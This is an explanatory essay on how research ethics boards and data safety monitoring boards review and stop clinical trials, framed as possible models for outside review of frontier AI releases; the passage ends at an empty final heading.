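# Ethics review boards and data safety monitoring boards as independent checks on research, and as models for reviewing frontier AI releases

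## What are these boards, and why were they created?

Two kinds of committee from outside the study team check medical research on people. An ethics review board reads a study's plan, and the study may not start until the board approves it. Americans call this board an institutional review board (IRB), and most other countries call it a research ethics committee. The United States has about 2,300 of them, according to *Institutional Ethics Committees Move Too Slowly, Critics Say* in the science magazine Undark. A data safety monitoring board (DSMB), also known as a data monitoring committee, is a group of outside experts who review results during a trial and recommend that it continue, change or stop.

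Ethics review boards and data safety monitoring boards grew out of separate worries in the United States of the 1960s. An ethics board can forbid a study, while a monitoring board formally only advises. Both are now candidate templates for deciding who outside an AI company should be able to hold back the release of one of its most capable models.

### A trial and the people in it

In a hypothetical trial, a drug company tests whether a new tablet prevents second heart attacks in 2,000 volunteers who have already had one. A computer assigns 1,000 of them by chance to the tablet and the other 1,000 to an identical-looking dummy, which makes the trial randomised. Any differences between the groups in age, habits or severity of illness are then due to luck, so a large gap in deaths probably comes from the tablet. The trial is also blinded, meaning that neither the patients nor their doctors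 know who is taking the drug. A doctor who knew might watch one group more closely, or interpret a doubtful chest pain in the drug's favour.

The company is the trial's sponsor. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) draft guidance *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024) repeats the legal definition of a sponsor as whoever "takes responsibility for and initiates" the trial. This can also be a university or a government agency. The doctors who run the trial in each hospital are its investigators, and the patients are its participants (older documents call them subjects). The protocol is the written plan, which the sponsor fixes before the first patient joins. It sets out who may enter, what dose they take, and which outcomes count.

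Unblinded data are results grouped by treatment. FDA counts a table of deaths under the headings A and B as unblinded, even if nobody has revealed which letter stands for the drug.

### Why the investigator's own judgment stopped being enough

Rules for investigators came before review committees. *Fifty Years Later* recounts that American judges at Nuremberg drew up the Nuremberg Code in August 1947, while trying Nazi doctors for experiments on concentration camp prisoners. The most salient of its ten points, according to *Institutional review boards*, is that all participation must be voluntary.

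Under a code, investigators still decide whether their own studies comply. A code is also hard to write. In the late 1950s, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's main funder of medical research, considered adopting the Nuremberg Code or a similar code but gave up, largely because nobody could write one that fit the whole range of experiments. *The Public Health Service Governing Research Involving Human Subjects* (Frankel, 1972) uses documents and interviews with the officials involved to reconstruct this decision and the ones that followed.

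From 1953, a committee at NIH's own research hospital, the Clinical Center, had to review every project on healthy volunteers. It reviewed projects on patients only if someone referred them, because officials thought it intrusive for an administrative body to come between doctor and patient. Patients therefore had less protection than healthy volunteers. James Shannon, NIH's director from 1955 to 1968, later noticed researchers calling a procedure safe because someone had already used it on patients.

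No such rule applied to universities and hospitals that worked on NIH grants, and few had made their own. Boston University researchers surveyed 86 departments of medicine in 1962, and 52 replied. Nine of those had a written procedure for clinical research, but only two of the procedures covered clinical research in general. Sixteen departments used special consent forms.

Two incidents made the gap clear to officials. At one university hospital, a surgeon transplanted an animal kidney into a patient without consulting anyone at the medical school. The transplant failed, and Shannon thought it had had no likelihood of helping the patient or producing new scientific information. At the Jewish Chronic Disease Hospital in Brooklyn, in 1963, the doctors Chester Southam and Emanuel Mandel ran a project in which patients were injected with cancer cells. They told the patients that the procedure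 was experimental but not that it involved cancer cells. New York State's disciplinary authorities censured both doctors and put them on probation. The US Public Health Service, NIH's parent agency, had partly funded the project. At an advisory meeting in 1965, one participant remarked that the Service would "look pretty bad" in court, since it had no way of even knowing about such a problem.

At that same meeting, Shannon argued in general terms that patients can reasonably rely on a doctor's judgment during treatment because the doctor wants what is good for them. In an experiment, the need for new knowledge replaces that aim. The doctor may then be unable to reach "a purely or a wholly objective assessment" of whether the procedure is ethical, so colleagues should discuss it beforehand. This argument applies to conscientious doctors who believe in the treatment as much as to callous ones,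 so it supports routine review of all investigators, not only punishment of offenders.

Others at NIH were reluctant. An internal group under Robert Livingston had warned in 1964 that any NIH attempt to set standards was likely to "inhibit, delay, or distort" clinical research. Shannon called that part of its report "wholly unsatisfactory" because he took it to mean that NIH should have no say in what scientists did with its funding inside their own institutions. The eventual policy was a compromise in which the government required every institution to have a review procedure but left the judgments to the institution. Dael Wolfle, who sat on the advisory council that endorsed the idea, explained to Frankel that national rules would have been either too vague to apply without interpretation or too specific to cover such varied research.

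William Stewart, the Surgeon General and head of the Public Health Service, issued the policy on 8 February 1966. The text, which Stewart (1966), in *Surgeon General's Directives on Human Experimentation*, reproduced with later revisions, barred any research grant for studies on people unless the applicant's institution arranged prior review by "a committee of his institutional associates". The committee had to make an independent judgment on three matters:

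- the rights and welfare of the people in the study
- the methods of obtaining their informed consent
- the risks and the potential medical benefits

A revision in July required that the reviewers have no vested interest in the project. According to the National Academies, a memorandum issued with the policy called for reviewers "free to assess his judgment without placing in jeopardy their own goals". Reviewers who share an employer with the investigator would find this standard hard to meet.

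### From exposure to statute

In *Laying ethical foundations for clinical research*, Harkness, Lederer and Wikler give much of the credit for modern research ethics to Henry Beecher, a Harvard anaesthetist. In 1965 Beecher described 18 unethical studies to a room of journalists. The *Journal of the American Medical Association* rejected a longer version, and *The New England Journal of Medicine* published a revision with 22 examples in June 1966. According to Harvard Magazine, investigators in some of these studies had withheld treatment from people with typhoid fever, infected mentally disabled children with hepatitis, or injected live cancer cells into people who did not know it. Beecher left out the investigators' names to spare them prosecution. The examples came from renowned universities and leading journals, so readers could no longer treat abuse as something only Nazi doctors did.

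Stewart's policy came out four months before Beecher's article, so it is hard to credit the article with producing the review committees. Frankel also judged that momentum within the Public Health Service was already strong. The article may well have mattered more for the federal rules that followed. Beecher did not want committees either. Harkness and colleagues explain that he doubted patients could ever give fully informed consent and thought the best protection was an intelligent, conscientious and compassionate investigator. Shannon considered such an investigator's judgment insufficient. Beecher's own evidence weakens his conclusion, since investigators respected in their profession had carried out most of the 22 studies.

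The Tuskegee syphilis study was the scandal that moved Congress to act. From 1932, researchers in Alabama followed about 400 Black men with syphilis to see how the disease developed without treatment. Many of the men did not know their diagnosis and thought they were receiving free medical care, according to *Contextualizing Contemporary Research Ethics Policies and Practices in Significant Historical Events*. The researchers withheld effective treatment long after it became generally available, and they openly published updates on the study's findings in the medical literature. The study ended only after the journalist Jean Heller reported on it in the *Washington Star* on 25 July 1972.

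*Why Human Subjects Research Protection Is Important* records that the US Public Health Service sponsored the study. The agency required independent review from its grantees in 1966 but continued its own study for six more years. Its policy covered grants to other institutions, so it did not protect people in the agency's own research.

Congressional hearings followed, and the *National Research Act* became law on 12 July 1974. It directed the government to require a formal assurance about ethics review from every institution that applied for a federal health grant or contract for research on people. It also gave the review committees their American name, institutional review boards. As in 1966, funding depended on ethics review, but the requirement was now set by statute, so no agency could withdraw it by itself.

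The Act also created a national commission of doctors, lawyers, ethicists and others to identify the principles that should guide such research. *The Belmont Report*, which the commission issued in April 1979, sets out three. Respect for persons means treating people as capable of deciding for themselves and protecting those who are not. In practice, this leads to informed consent. Beneficence requires researchers to avoid harm and to weigh a study's risks against its benefits. Justice concerns who bears the burdens of research and who gains from it. The commission's example of injustice was Tuskegee, where researchers used poor, rural Black men to study a disease that occurs in every population.

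The commission also had to define research, because the definition determines what a board reviews. It distinguished treatment, which aims only to help a particular patient, from research, which aims to test a hypothesis and add to general knowledge. Any activity with an element of research should be reviewed, but a doctor who tries something new on one patient is not automatically doing research. The surgeon with the animal kidney might therefore have avoided review by calling the operation treatment. To address this, the commission said medical committees should insist that major innovations enter a formal research project early.

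### The separate origin of monitoring boards

Ethics review as the 1966 policy conceived it happens before there are any results, so it cannot detect harm that emerges during a trial. Suppose that after a year of the heart-tablet trial, 60 people on the new tablet have died and 40 on the dummy tablet. No single doctor would notice, because some heart patients die whatever they take and each hospital sees only a few of the deaths. FDA makes the same point about heart attacks in older people: when an event is common anyway, an investigator cannot tell from one case whether the drug caused it, so somebody has to compare the rates in the two groups. To do that, somebody must look at unblinded data while the trial is still running.

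Some clinical trials had used data monitoring committees since the early 1960s. In May 1967, an outside advisory group introduced the idea of a formal committee for this task in recommendations to the US National Heart Institute, part of NIH. The recommendations became known as the Greenberg Report. FDA summarises the reasoning in *Establishment and Operation of Clinical Trial Data Monitoring Committees* (2006). Someone must monitor the accumulating data to keep participants safe, but people closely involved in designing and conducting a trial may not be able to interpret those data with full objectivity, so outside experts should do it.

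Like Shannon's argument two years earlier, this one is based on distrust of the judgment of people with a stake in the study. Monitoring adds another problem, because knowing the interim results can itself undermine the trial. If the company knows that its tablet is doing worse, any change it makes to the protocol, such as admitting healthier patients or counting a different outcome, looks like an attempt to rescue the result. The FDA holds that changes made by organisers who have seen the interim comparison "inevitably impair the credibility" of the findings, and this applies even when the sponsor is honest. If only an outside board has seen the data, the organisers can still adjust the trial when, for example, another study reports important findings.

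Monitoring boards began in large trials run by NIH, the Department of Veterans Affairs and similar government bodies abroad to test whether a treatment prevented death or serious illness. Few companies used them until the 1990s, and no scandal or act of Congress pushed them into general use. FDA gives several reasons for the change. More company trials were measuring deaths and serious illness, and more were joint projects with government agencies that often required a board. Scientists had grown more aware that poor conduct or analysis could bias a result, especially when a trial stopped early because the drug seemed to work. Ethics boards were worried about safety in trials spread over many hospitals. Statisticians were also developing better methods for looking at results partway through a trial without raising the risk of a false positive.

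Since 2006, monitoring boards have spread further, into trials on rare diseases and newborns and into some early-stage studies, but they remain largely voluntary. The FDA strongly recommends one wherever participants risk death or serious harm, but its regulations require one only for emergency research on people who cannot give consent.

| | Ethics review board | Data safety monitoring board |
|---|---|---|
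| When does it act? | Before the study begins, and again if the plan changes | While the trial is running |
| What does it see? | The protocol, the consent forms and the expected risks and benefits | The accumulating results, usually unblinded |
| Who appoints it? | Usually the research institution; some boards are commercial firms that sponsors hire | The sponsor |
| Does its "no" bind? | Yes: the study may not go ahead without approval | Formally no: the sponsor makes the final decision |

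## What can an ethics review board block?

A US ethics review board gets its power to block research from two sets of federal rules. The Common Rule, part of the Code of Federal Regulations' *Protection of Human Subjects* (2017), covers research on people that a federal agency conducts, funds or otherwise regulates. The FDA's rules, *Institutional review boards*, cover trials of drugs, medical devices and other products under its authority, regardless of who funds them. The company with the heart tablet would need a board's approval even if it took no government money. If NIH paid part of the cost, the trial would have to satisfy both sets. A privately funded psychology experiment with no drug or device falls outside both, though state law or the institution's own policy may still require review.

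The Common Rule defines research much as the Belmont commission did, but it explicitly excludes journalism, oral history, public health surveillance and authorised intelligence or defence operations. A board cannot block these activities, however risky they are, because they never come before it.

### From submission to vote

The heart-tablet investigator sends the board the protocol and the consent form. How much scrutiny they get depends mainly on the risk.

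Exempt research avoids most of the review process. Under the Common Rule, this includes ordinary classroom studies, anonymous surveys, taste tests and harmless experiments such as having adults solve puzzles in a noisy room. A survey that records sensitive answers in a way that could identify people can still be exempt, but the board must check its privacy arrangements. The FDA exempts much less. Its main exception is the emergency use of an experimental product on someone whose life is in danger, which must be reported to the board within five working days.

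Expedited review is for minor changes to approved studies and for types of research on a published government list. The listed research must carry no more than minimal risk, meaning no more harm or discomfort than people encounter in daily life or in a routine medical examination. The board's chair alone, or experienced members the chair picks, can approve such a study or demand changes without a meeting. Only the full board, at a meeting, can disapprove it.

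An untested heart drug carries more than minimal risk, so this trial goes to the full board. The board must have at least five members. At least one must work mainly in science, at least one must work mainly outside it, and at least one must have no tie to the institution, directly or through close family. The rules don't prevent one person, such as a retired schoolteacher, from being both the non-scientist and the outsider. A member with a conflicting interest may supply information but may take no other part in the review. The board may invite specialists to advise, but they cannot vote.

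More than half of the board's members must attend, including a non-scientist, but the rules do not require the member from outside the institution to be there. Approval needs a majority of those present, so an abstention has the same effect as a vote against. On a five-member board, three people can hold the meeting and two of them can approve the trial.

An ethics review board can require changes to a study as well as approve or disapprove it. The University of Pennsylvania's *IRB Determination Guidance* (2023) describes how that university's board handles each case. If the board wants specific edits that the investigator only has to accept, such as a sentence about bleeding in the consent form, the chair can check them and approve the study without a second meeting. If it wants substantive changes that bear on the legal criteria, it postpones its decision, and the full board reviews the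 new version. The board disapproves research that fails the criteria and that modifications cannot fix. It must then give its reasons in writing and let the investigator respond, in writing or in person.

### The approval criteria

The Common Rule allows a board to approve a study only if it finds that all of these conditions hold:

1. The study keeps risks to participants as low as sound design allows, using procedures that patients would undergo anyway where that is appropriate.
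2. The remaining risks are reasonable in relation to any benefits for participants and to the importance of the knowledge the study should produce.
3. The selection of participants is fair.
4. Investigators will seek informed consent from each participant or a legal representative.
5. They will document that consent, unless the board has grounds to waive the paperwork.
6. Where appropriate, the plan provides for monitoring the data to keep participants safe.
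7. Where appropriate, the plan protects privacy and keeps the data confidential.

Studies of people who are vulnerable to pressure, such as children, prisoners or the very poor, also need extra safeguards.

The FDA's list of criteria is almost word for word the same. When the FDA adopted its rules in 1981, it described their requirements for how boards are structured and how they operate as identical to the health department's. Avoiding federal money therefore does little to change the criteria a company's research must meet.

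Under the sixth condition, an ethics board that thinks the heart trial needs independent monitoring of its death rate can withhold approval until the sponsor sets up a data safety monitoring board.

The first condition mentions sound design, but people have disagreed about how far that requires the board to judge the science. The National Academies' *Selected Studies of IRB Operations* describes one such dispute. In 1982 Jerry Goldman and Martin Katz reported that a substantial number of university boards had approved test protocols with deliberate scientific flaws. The chair of one board replied that judging scientific design was not their responsibility. Current British policy is close to the chair's view. The UK Health Departments' *UK Research Ethics Committee (REC) Policy Document* (2026) leaves the quality of the science to the sponsor and expert reviewers, and the committee only seeks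 assurance that someone has checked it.

### Harms outside the board's remit

A board weighs only the risks that come from the research itself. If the heart patients would take aspirin anyway, the risks of aspirin do not count against the trial. Under both sets of rules, the board also "should not consider possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research" as risks within its responsibility. The regulations give effects on public policy as an example.

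Suppose that psychologists pay volunteers to read fraudulent emails and record which wording fools the most people. The board can ask whether the volunteers will feel humiliated and whether their answers will stay private. It cannot refuse the study on the grounds that criminals could use the published results to cheat thousands of other people. Similarly, a board reviewing the heart tablet could not object that a successful but very expensive drug might force hospitals to cut other treatments.

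The second condition lets a board count the importance of the knowledge in a study's favour, but the clause stops it from counting harmful uses of that knowledge against the study. The approval criteria do not mention people outside the study, although the rules elsewhere require institutions to promptly report unanticipated problems involving risks to participants "or others".

Neither regulation gives a reason for the clause, but it is fairly easy to defend. A handful of doctors and local residents have no special skill in predicting what society will do with a finding. A board that could weigh those effects could also block a study of welfare payments or policing because its members disliked what it might show. The drawback is that these rules give nobody else the job of considering such harms. A committee with the same remit would have little to consider when reviewing the release of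 an AI model whose dangers fall mainly on people who were never in a study.

British committees have a somewhat broader remit. They consider benefits to "other individuals or groups" as well as to participants, and measures to protect the interests of the general public. They may also consider any other issue they think relevant to these matters.

### Powers after approval

An approved study remains under the board's authority. The FDA requires the board to review it again at least once a year, and more often if the risk warrants it. The Common Rule used to require this too, but the version that took general effect in January 2019 drops the requirement for most low-risk research and for studies that have reached data analysis. The board may send someone to watch investigators obtain consent. Investigators need its approval to change the study, unless they are removing an apparent immediate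 hazard to participants.

A board can also suspend or terminate its approval if investigators are not following its requirements, or if the research has been associated with "unexpected serious harm" to participants. It must state its reasons and promptly report the decision to the investigator, the institution's officials and the federal agency concerned.

On paper, this power is stronger than any a monitoring board has, because the ethics board can halt the trial on its own authority. But the ethics board can lack the information it needs to use that power. If it sees only reports of individual deaths, it would miss the excess deaths among patients taking the heart tablet, just as the doctors in each hospital would. Deaths among heart patients are serious but hardly unexpected, so the reports alone might not even meet the test for suspension.

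In Britain, an ethics committee may reconsider a favourable opinion if it learns something new, but the medicines regulator decides whether to stop a drug trial. If the committee concludes that it would not have approved the trial had it known the new information, its staff notify the regulator. Where no law names an enforcement body, the committee tells the sponsor and the chief investigator that its opinion is no longer favourable. Under the UK policy, committees rely on the information in an application without investigating whether it is true.

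### Who can overrule a refusal

Officials of a US institution can reject a study that its board has approved, but they cannot allow one that the board has not approved. Both sets of federal rules contain this provision. If the board approves the heart trial, for example, the hospital's director may still reject it as too risky, too costly or bad for the hospital's name. The provision protects the board from the people with most to gain from a grant or a company contract, but it also means that a study the board wrongly refused has to go back to a board, because officials cannot correct that mistake themselves.

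A board's refusal has force because going ahead without approval can mean losing federal funding or access to the market. A federal agency may fund a study only after the institution has certified that a board approved it. The FDA may ignore data from a trial that had no proper review, and a company needs trial data to sell a new drug. The FDA can also disqualify a board that repeatedly breaks the rules, and it can go to court.

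A board's veto binds the institution, the investigator and the sponsor, but the government can waive the requirement for board review. The head of a federal agency may waive parts of the Common Rule for particular studies, normally with public notice, as long as the alternative arrangements fit the principles of the Belmont Report. The FDA may waive its own rules, including the requirement for board review, at a sponsor's request.

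A refusal may also cover less than the whole trial, because a board's approval means that a study may take place at a given institution. If 40 hospitals join a company's heart trial and each uses its own board, one board's refusal keeps the trial out of only that hospital. Since January 2020, the Common Rule has required most federally supported research to use a single board for all its American sites, so that board's refusal would stop the study across the country. The FDA's rules do not prohibit a sponsor from taking a rejected protocol to another board. This gap matters more where commercial boards compete for sponsors' fees.

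The UK has a formal appeal process for unfavourable ethics committee opinions. *Appeal Against Unfavourable Ethics Committee Opinion*, a schedule to *The Medicines for Human Use (Clinical Trials) Regulations 2004*, set out the procedure for drug trials. The national authority for ethics committees could send the application to a different committee or refer the opinion to a special panel. Under the regulations, a favourable opinion from the panel met the legal requirement for ethics approval. The UK Health Departments' policy, in force since April 2026, keeps a right of appeal for drug trials and other research.

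The Health Research Authority's *Annual report Research Ethics Committees (RECs) England* records seven appeals between April 2023 and March 2024, all of which the authority allowed to proceed. A second committee approved four of the studies and rejected one. In the other two cases, staff advised the applicants to submit a new application because the study needed so many changes. The four reversals suggest that some refusals depend on which committee reads the application, but seven cases are too few for a reliable reversal rate, and applicants presumably appeal when they think they have a good case.

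Federal law gives American investigators no right to appeal a board's disapproval. They can respond to it, but only to the board that issued it. Institutions can add an appeal procedure, and about half had one in a survey of boards' work in 1974–75. Officials cannot approve research that a board has not approved, so an appeal can succeed only if a board approves the research. Sponsors in Britain cannot overrule a committee either, but the British system gives them a second independent hearing.

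### How often boards refuse

In the published counts, boards rarely refuse a study outright but often request changes. The English figures in the table come from the Health Research Authority's report, and the American figures come from studies that the National Academies summarised.

| Applications | Approved as submitted | Sent back or approved with comments | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 61 US institutions, 1974–75 | 44% | 50% | Not given separately |
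| One US teaching hospital, 168 new protocols (published 1984) | 28% | 64% approved with comments, 8% deferred | None |
| US political science projects (published 1987) | 159 projects | 22 projects | None |
| England, 608 drug trials, 2023–24 | Not an option at first review | All, at first review | 27 trials (4%) |
| England, other studies at full meetings, 2023–24 | Not given | 70% at first review | Not given |

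Committees could give the English drug trials only a provisional opinion at first, because applicants receive the ethics decision and the medicines regulator's decision together. The 100% figure therefore reflects the procedure, not the quality of the applications. The 4% figure is more informative, and it barely changes for the 84 first-stage trials, of which committees refused three. The three American figures are decades old, and one comes from a single hospital and another from a single academic discipline, so they are weak evidence of how often US boards refuse studies now.

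Counts of refusals also leave out studies that investigators abandon. At the teaching hospital, the board rejected no protocols but deferred 13. Investigators revised nine of these and won approval. They dropped the other four, though some investigators may have had other reasons to stop. The procedure encourages this outcome because a board can table a study and wait, but to disapprove one it must hold a vote of the full board and give written reasons.

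Low refusal rates could mean that boards are lenient. In 1969 Bernard Barber and colleagues surveyed 300 biomedical boards and found that 34% had never modified or rejected a project. For a 1996 report, a federal advisory committee on radiation experiments rated 125 studies that government agencies had approved and funded in the early 1990s, and gave 14% of them one of the two worst scores on a five-point scale of ethical concern.

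But boards often require changes, and these requests are a better measure of a board's power than its refusals, because an investigator who cannot start without approval has to treat a request as an order. By 1974–75, boards were modifying or querying half of all projects. The National Research Act may have given boards more power, but the 1969 survey results were counts of boards and the later results were counts of projects, so comparing them does not show how much changed.

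The largest share of the boards' modifications in 1974–75 concerned consent forms and procedures, but the revised forms were on average no more readable or complete than the originals. At least in that period, the boards seem to have used much of their influence on wording changes that did participants little good.

A board's veto can also affect studies before they are submitted, if investigators plan them to pass. A little evidence for this comes from an institution that began checking protocols before they reached its board. *How Instituting a Formalized Pre-IRB Review Process Improves IRB Review Outcomes*, published by PRIM&R, a US association for people who work in research ethics, compared protocols from before and after the change. The board attached 38% fewer demands to protocols that had gone through the early check. Without the check, 60% of new protocols needed two or more meetings,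 far more than with it. Other changes at the institution could have contributed, and fewer demands might only mean tidier paperwork. Still, the institution set up a process to meet its board's expectations in advance.

The prospect of refusal may also keep investigators from proposing dangerous studies, but this is much harder to establish. An investigator who drops an idea because no board would accept it never submits an application that could be counted. Most of the veto's effect may come from deterring careless or reckless plans in this way, though it may also deter some good research.

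## How does a data safety monitoring board work, and who makes the final decision?

A data safety monitoring board meets repeatedly during the heart-tablet trial to look at results by treatment group, which the ethics review board generally does not see. Some trials may need only one meeting a year, but boards meet more often when patients face greater danger, and at short notice if a safety problem seems to be emerging.

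### The charter

In its 2006 guidance, the FDA accepts boards with as few as three members. Most boards consist of doctors from the relevant speciality and at least one statistician. Ideally, they meet before the trial starts to review the protocol and consent form and agree with the sponsor on how to monitor the results.

The board's charter records this agreement. Either the sponsor or the board drafts the charter, and the other must accept it. It covers who may attend each part of a meeting, how many members must be present, which reports the board receives and which recommendations it can make. In its 2024 draft guidance, the FDA asks that every member agree to the charter before the first interim analysis (a planned look at the results before the trial is complete), and preferably before the first patient joins. If the sponsor and the board were still settling the rules when results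 came in, outsiders could suspect them of choosing rules that favoured the tablet.

Charters have grown longer and more detailed since 2006. The Clinical Trials Transformation Initiative (CTTI, 2025), which recommends ways to improve trials, wants them to be short and free of legal language. It also thinks boards should be able to request an unplanned analysis or call an extra meeting without telling the sponsor. Otherwise, a sudden request could reveal that the board has seen something worrying.

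### The statistician's report

The patients' results go to an independent statistician, who has no vote on the board and, ideally, no part in running the trial. The statistician matches each result to the treatment the patient received and writes a report in two parts. The open part pools all the patients and covers matters such as how many have joined, how many have dropped out and how late the hospitals are with their data. The closed part compares deaths and other outcomes between the treatment groups.

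Printed copies often call the groups A and B in case a copy is lost, and members separately receive the key showing which group took the drug. Some people have argued that boards should never have the key, because members may judge more objectively without it. The FDA rejected this idea in 2006. Suppose group A has had 60 deaths and group B 40. If group A took the drug, the board may want to stop the trial, since it usually takes less proof to protect people from a harmful drug than to declare a drug effective. If group A took the placebo, the same gap may not justify stopping. Without the key, members could not tell which was the case.

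The statistician who designed the trial knows it best and has traditionally prepared these reports too. The FDA acknowledged in 2006 that this had mostly worked. Problems arise when the organisers discuss a change, such as admitting healthier patients, and the statistician knows from the reports which option would make the drug look better. Even a statistician who says nothing might reveal something through a facial expression. The FDA therefore sees advantages in having the reports prepared by an outsider who takes no part in decisions about the trial's design, as long as this person has enough time and data to get to know the trial well.

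### The meeting

Many meetings include an open session, in which the sponsor's representatives, investigators and sometimes FDA staff discuss the open part of the report with the board. They can explain why one hospital's data are late, or tell the board that a similar drug has just failed in another trial. CTTI suggests admitting only the sponsor's trial leaders and meeting in a neutral place that is not particularly luxurious.

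For the closed session, everyone leaves except the board and the independent statistician, and they go through the results by group. If a sponsor keeps its own people in the room despite the risks, the FDA recommends that the board be able to hold a further session for members only.

The board compares deaths, other main outcomes and serious side effects between the groups. It has to allow for chance, because among dozens of side effects a few will differ even if the drug is harmless. For the main outcome, members usually have a stopping boundary, a threshold set in advance that a result must cross before they would normally advise stopping. They may still recommend continuing after a result crosses it, for example if the tablet is clearly preventing heart attacks but a new safety concern makes it uncertain whether the benefit outweighs the risk.

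### Why boards need efficacy data

Suppose 30 patients on the heart tablet have had serious bleeding, against 10 on the dummy tablet. A board with only safety data would see that the heart tablet triples the risk of bleeding, and might call for a stop. But if the tablet had also cut heart attacks from 100 to 60, stopping could do patients more harm than good. If heart attacks were equally common in both groups, the tablet would be causing bleeding without preventing heart attacks.

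For this reason, the FDA's 2024 draft guidance asks sponsors to give boards comparative efficacy results, which show how well the treatment works, alongside the safety data, even when the purpose of the review is safety. The FDA had already called weighing risks against benefits the board's "most critical responsibility" in its earlier guidance, but the draft is more explicit about the data this requires.

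A company may also have a separate safety team that watches for side effects across all its trials of a drug. The FDA does not want that team to see efficacy results, because the team only has to judge whether a possible danger needs reporting. A board has to judge whether patients should keep taking the drug, so it may reasonably advise continuing a trial even after it suspects that the drug causes a serious side effect.

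Access to efficacy data also creates a risk of error. Early results are unstable, and a board that repeatedly checks the data on a useless drug has a substantial chance of seeing an apparent benefit at least once. Even a board that is mainly watching for harm may see a benefit so striking that it feels obliged to stop the trial. The FDA therefore wants the sponsor and the board to agree on criteria for early stopping before anyone sees how the treatment groups compare.

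### The recommendation

Most often, the board advises the sponsor to continue the trial as designed, and its report may contain little more than that sentence. It can also recommend that the sponsor:

- modify the trial, for example by lowering the dose, excluding patients at special risk, or telling participants about a new danger and asking for their consent again
- pause enrolment or treatment until an uncertainty has been resolved
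- stop the trial because the drug is harmful, because it clearly works, or because of futility, meaning that the trial is highly unlikely to show a benefit even if it runs to the end

The board can propose changes that make the trial safer, but the FDA advises against letting it redesign the trial in other ways. If members had seen the tablet preventing strokes but not heart attacks, they could make the trial succeed by choosing strokes as its main outcome. Proposals for those other changes should come from the sponsor or the trial's steering committee, whose members have not seen the comparison.

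CTTI advises boards to send recommendations to senior people with the authority to act on them, not to the staff who run the trial. The board explains its reasons but shares only the interim data the sponsor needs to make a decision. The minutes of the closed session generally stay confidential until the trial ends.

### How leaked results damage a trial

Suppose that after six months the heart trial has had 12 deaths on the tablet and 20 on the dummy, and the news reaches the hospitals. Some doctors might stop enrolling patients because they no longer think it fair to give anyone the dummy. Others might watch the patients they believe to be on the tablet more closely. Participants could drop out and ask for the tablet. The gap of eight deaths may be due to luck, but after the leak the trial might never show whether it was.

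A leak of interim results to the sponsor casts doubt on any later change to the protocol. Trials that run for several years often need changes for good reasons, such as the approval of a new drug or trouble with enrolment. The FDA warns that if the sponsor knows the interim results, nobody may be able to measure or correct the bias in such a change. Not knowing the results also helps protect a company from trouble with securities law, presumably because employees cannot trade on results they haven't seen.

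Companies still have commercial reasons to look at results early, for example to decide whether to build a factory. The FDA advises against this and notes that early results are imprecise and therefore a poor basis for such decisions. If a company has a compelling need, it should submit written questions, preferably ones with yes-or-no answers. Only the employees who need the answers should get them, and those employees should then stay out of managing the trial.

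The rule has exceptions. When doctors expect a treatment to be severely toxic, the sponsor may have to follow unblinded safety data continuously, despite the risk to the trial.

### The sponsor decides

A board that believes the heart tablet is killing people can recommend stopping the trial but cannot end it. In its 2006 guidance, the FDA states that a monitoring board is advisory "in almost all cases" and that the sponsor decides whether to accept advice to stop. The agency says it will "rarely, if ever" tell a sponsor which decision to make. Its 2024 draft guidance also leaves the final decision to the sponsor.

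The sponsor makes the final decision because it is legally responsible for the trial and may know about other studies of the drug. If the board recommends stopping because the tablet works, the sponsor has to consider whether the data show how long the benefit lasts and what the side effects are. The FDA encourages sponsors to discuss this with the agency, because a trial that stops early may not support approval. But a company also has a financial interest in the drug's success, which can conflict with patients' safety.

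FDA regulations require a monitoring board only for emergency research without consent from all the participants (section 50.24), which might include a trial of a treatment for unconscious accident victims. Funders can require boards for other trials. According to NINR, the nursing research institute at NIH, NIH requires one for multi-site trials it funds that involve potential risk to participants.

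### What gives the recommendation force

A sponsor can reject the board's advice, but it may not be able to keep the reasons for that advice private. If the board recommends a change because serious side effects are more common in the treated group, the sponsor must investigate whether it has to report them. If it finds a reasonable possibility that the drug caused an unexpected increase, it must send the evidence to the FDA and inform all the investigators. The sponsor makes that judgment itself, which leaves it some room to avoid reporting. To limit this discretion, the FDA asks sponsors to disclose every safety recommendation, including those about side effects that do not count as serious, but the law does not require them to.

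Ethics review boards can also make a monitoring board's advice binding. Investigators, or the sponsor in device trials, must tell them about significant new information, which may include the monitoring board's recommendation. That recommendation can give an ethics review board grounds to suspend the trial that it could not find in reports of individual deaths, though a local board can stop the trial only at its own hospital.

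CTTI has a procedure for open disagreements between a sponsor and its monitoring board. They first try to resolve the matter themselves. If they fail, the sponsor decides, then sends its decision, its reasons and the board's written advice to regulators and ethics review boards, which can act independently. The procedure is voluntary, so its reliability depends on the charter that adopts it. Advarra's *The Data Monitoring Committee Charter Is Now a Strategic Governance Document* (2026) recommends that charters also state how quickly a sponsor must respond. Advarra sells monitoring services and has an interest in more elaborate charters, but a deadline is sensible because without one a sponsor could delay a decision while patients continued taking the drug.

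A sponsor that ignores a board's warning also has to expect that regulators will find out, because the FDA can request the board's minutes and the interim data once a trial is complete. Publication is a weaker check, since a charter can restrict what board members disclose even after the results are public. Liability and reputation probably matter too. If patients died after a company rejected written advice to stop, that advice would be damaging evidence in court, and doctors might distrust the company's later trials.

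Overruling the board can also make the trial less useful. The sponsor's leaders usually have to see some of the interim results to judge the board's advice. If they then continue the trial, what they saw could bias their later decisions. The FDA suggests limiting what the board releases until the sponsor has decided, but some damage to the trial may be unavoidable.

### When a board is useful

The FDA recommends considering a board when an interim result could make it unethical to continue, when there is already reason to fear serious side effects, or when participants are fragile, such as children or the very old. Large, long trials at many hospitals are also good candidates. Boards cost money and make a trial more complicated, so the FDA advised sponsors in 2006 not to use them for every trial. A short trial of a drug that only relieves symptoms seldom needs one, because even if the drug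 plainly works, there is usually no urgent ethical reason to stop before collecting the full safety data.

A board can also be impractical when a trial moves quickly. If a trial enrols everyone within three weeks and treats them for five days, the last patient may have finished before the board can meet. A planned pause solves this problem. For example, the investigators could give 20 people a low dose, then wait for the board to review the results before giving anyone a higher one. In an ordinary trial, by contrast, treatment continues unless somebody intervenes. Another option is a single independent monitor, who can respond faster than a committee.

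NIH's current monitoring policy dates from 1998 and covers clinical trials. According to CITI Program's *Draft Update to Data and Safety Monitoring Policy*, a proposal of 2 November 2026 would cover all the clinical research that NIH supports. Almost two-thirds of that research is not clinical trials. Each study would need an approved monitoring plan suited to its risks before work with participants began, but the plan would not have to include a board. NIH is accepting comments until 6 January 2027.

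### Current status of the guidance

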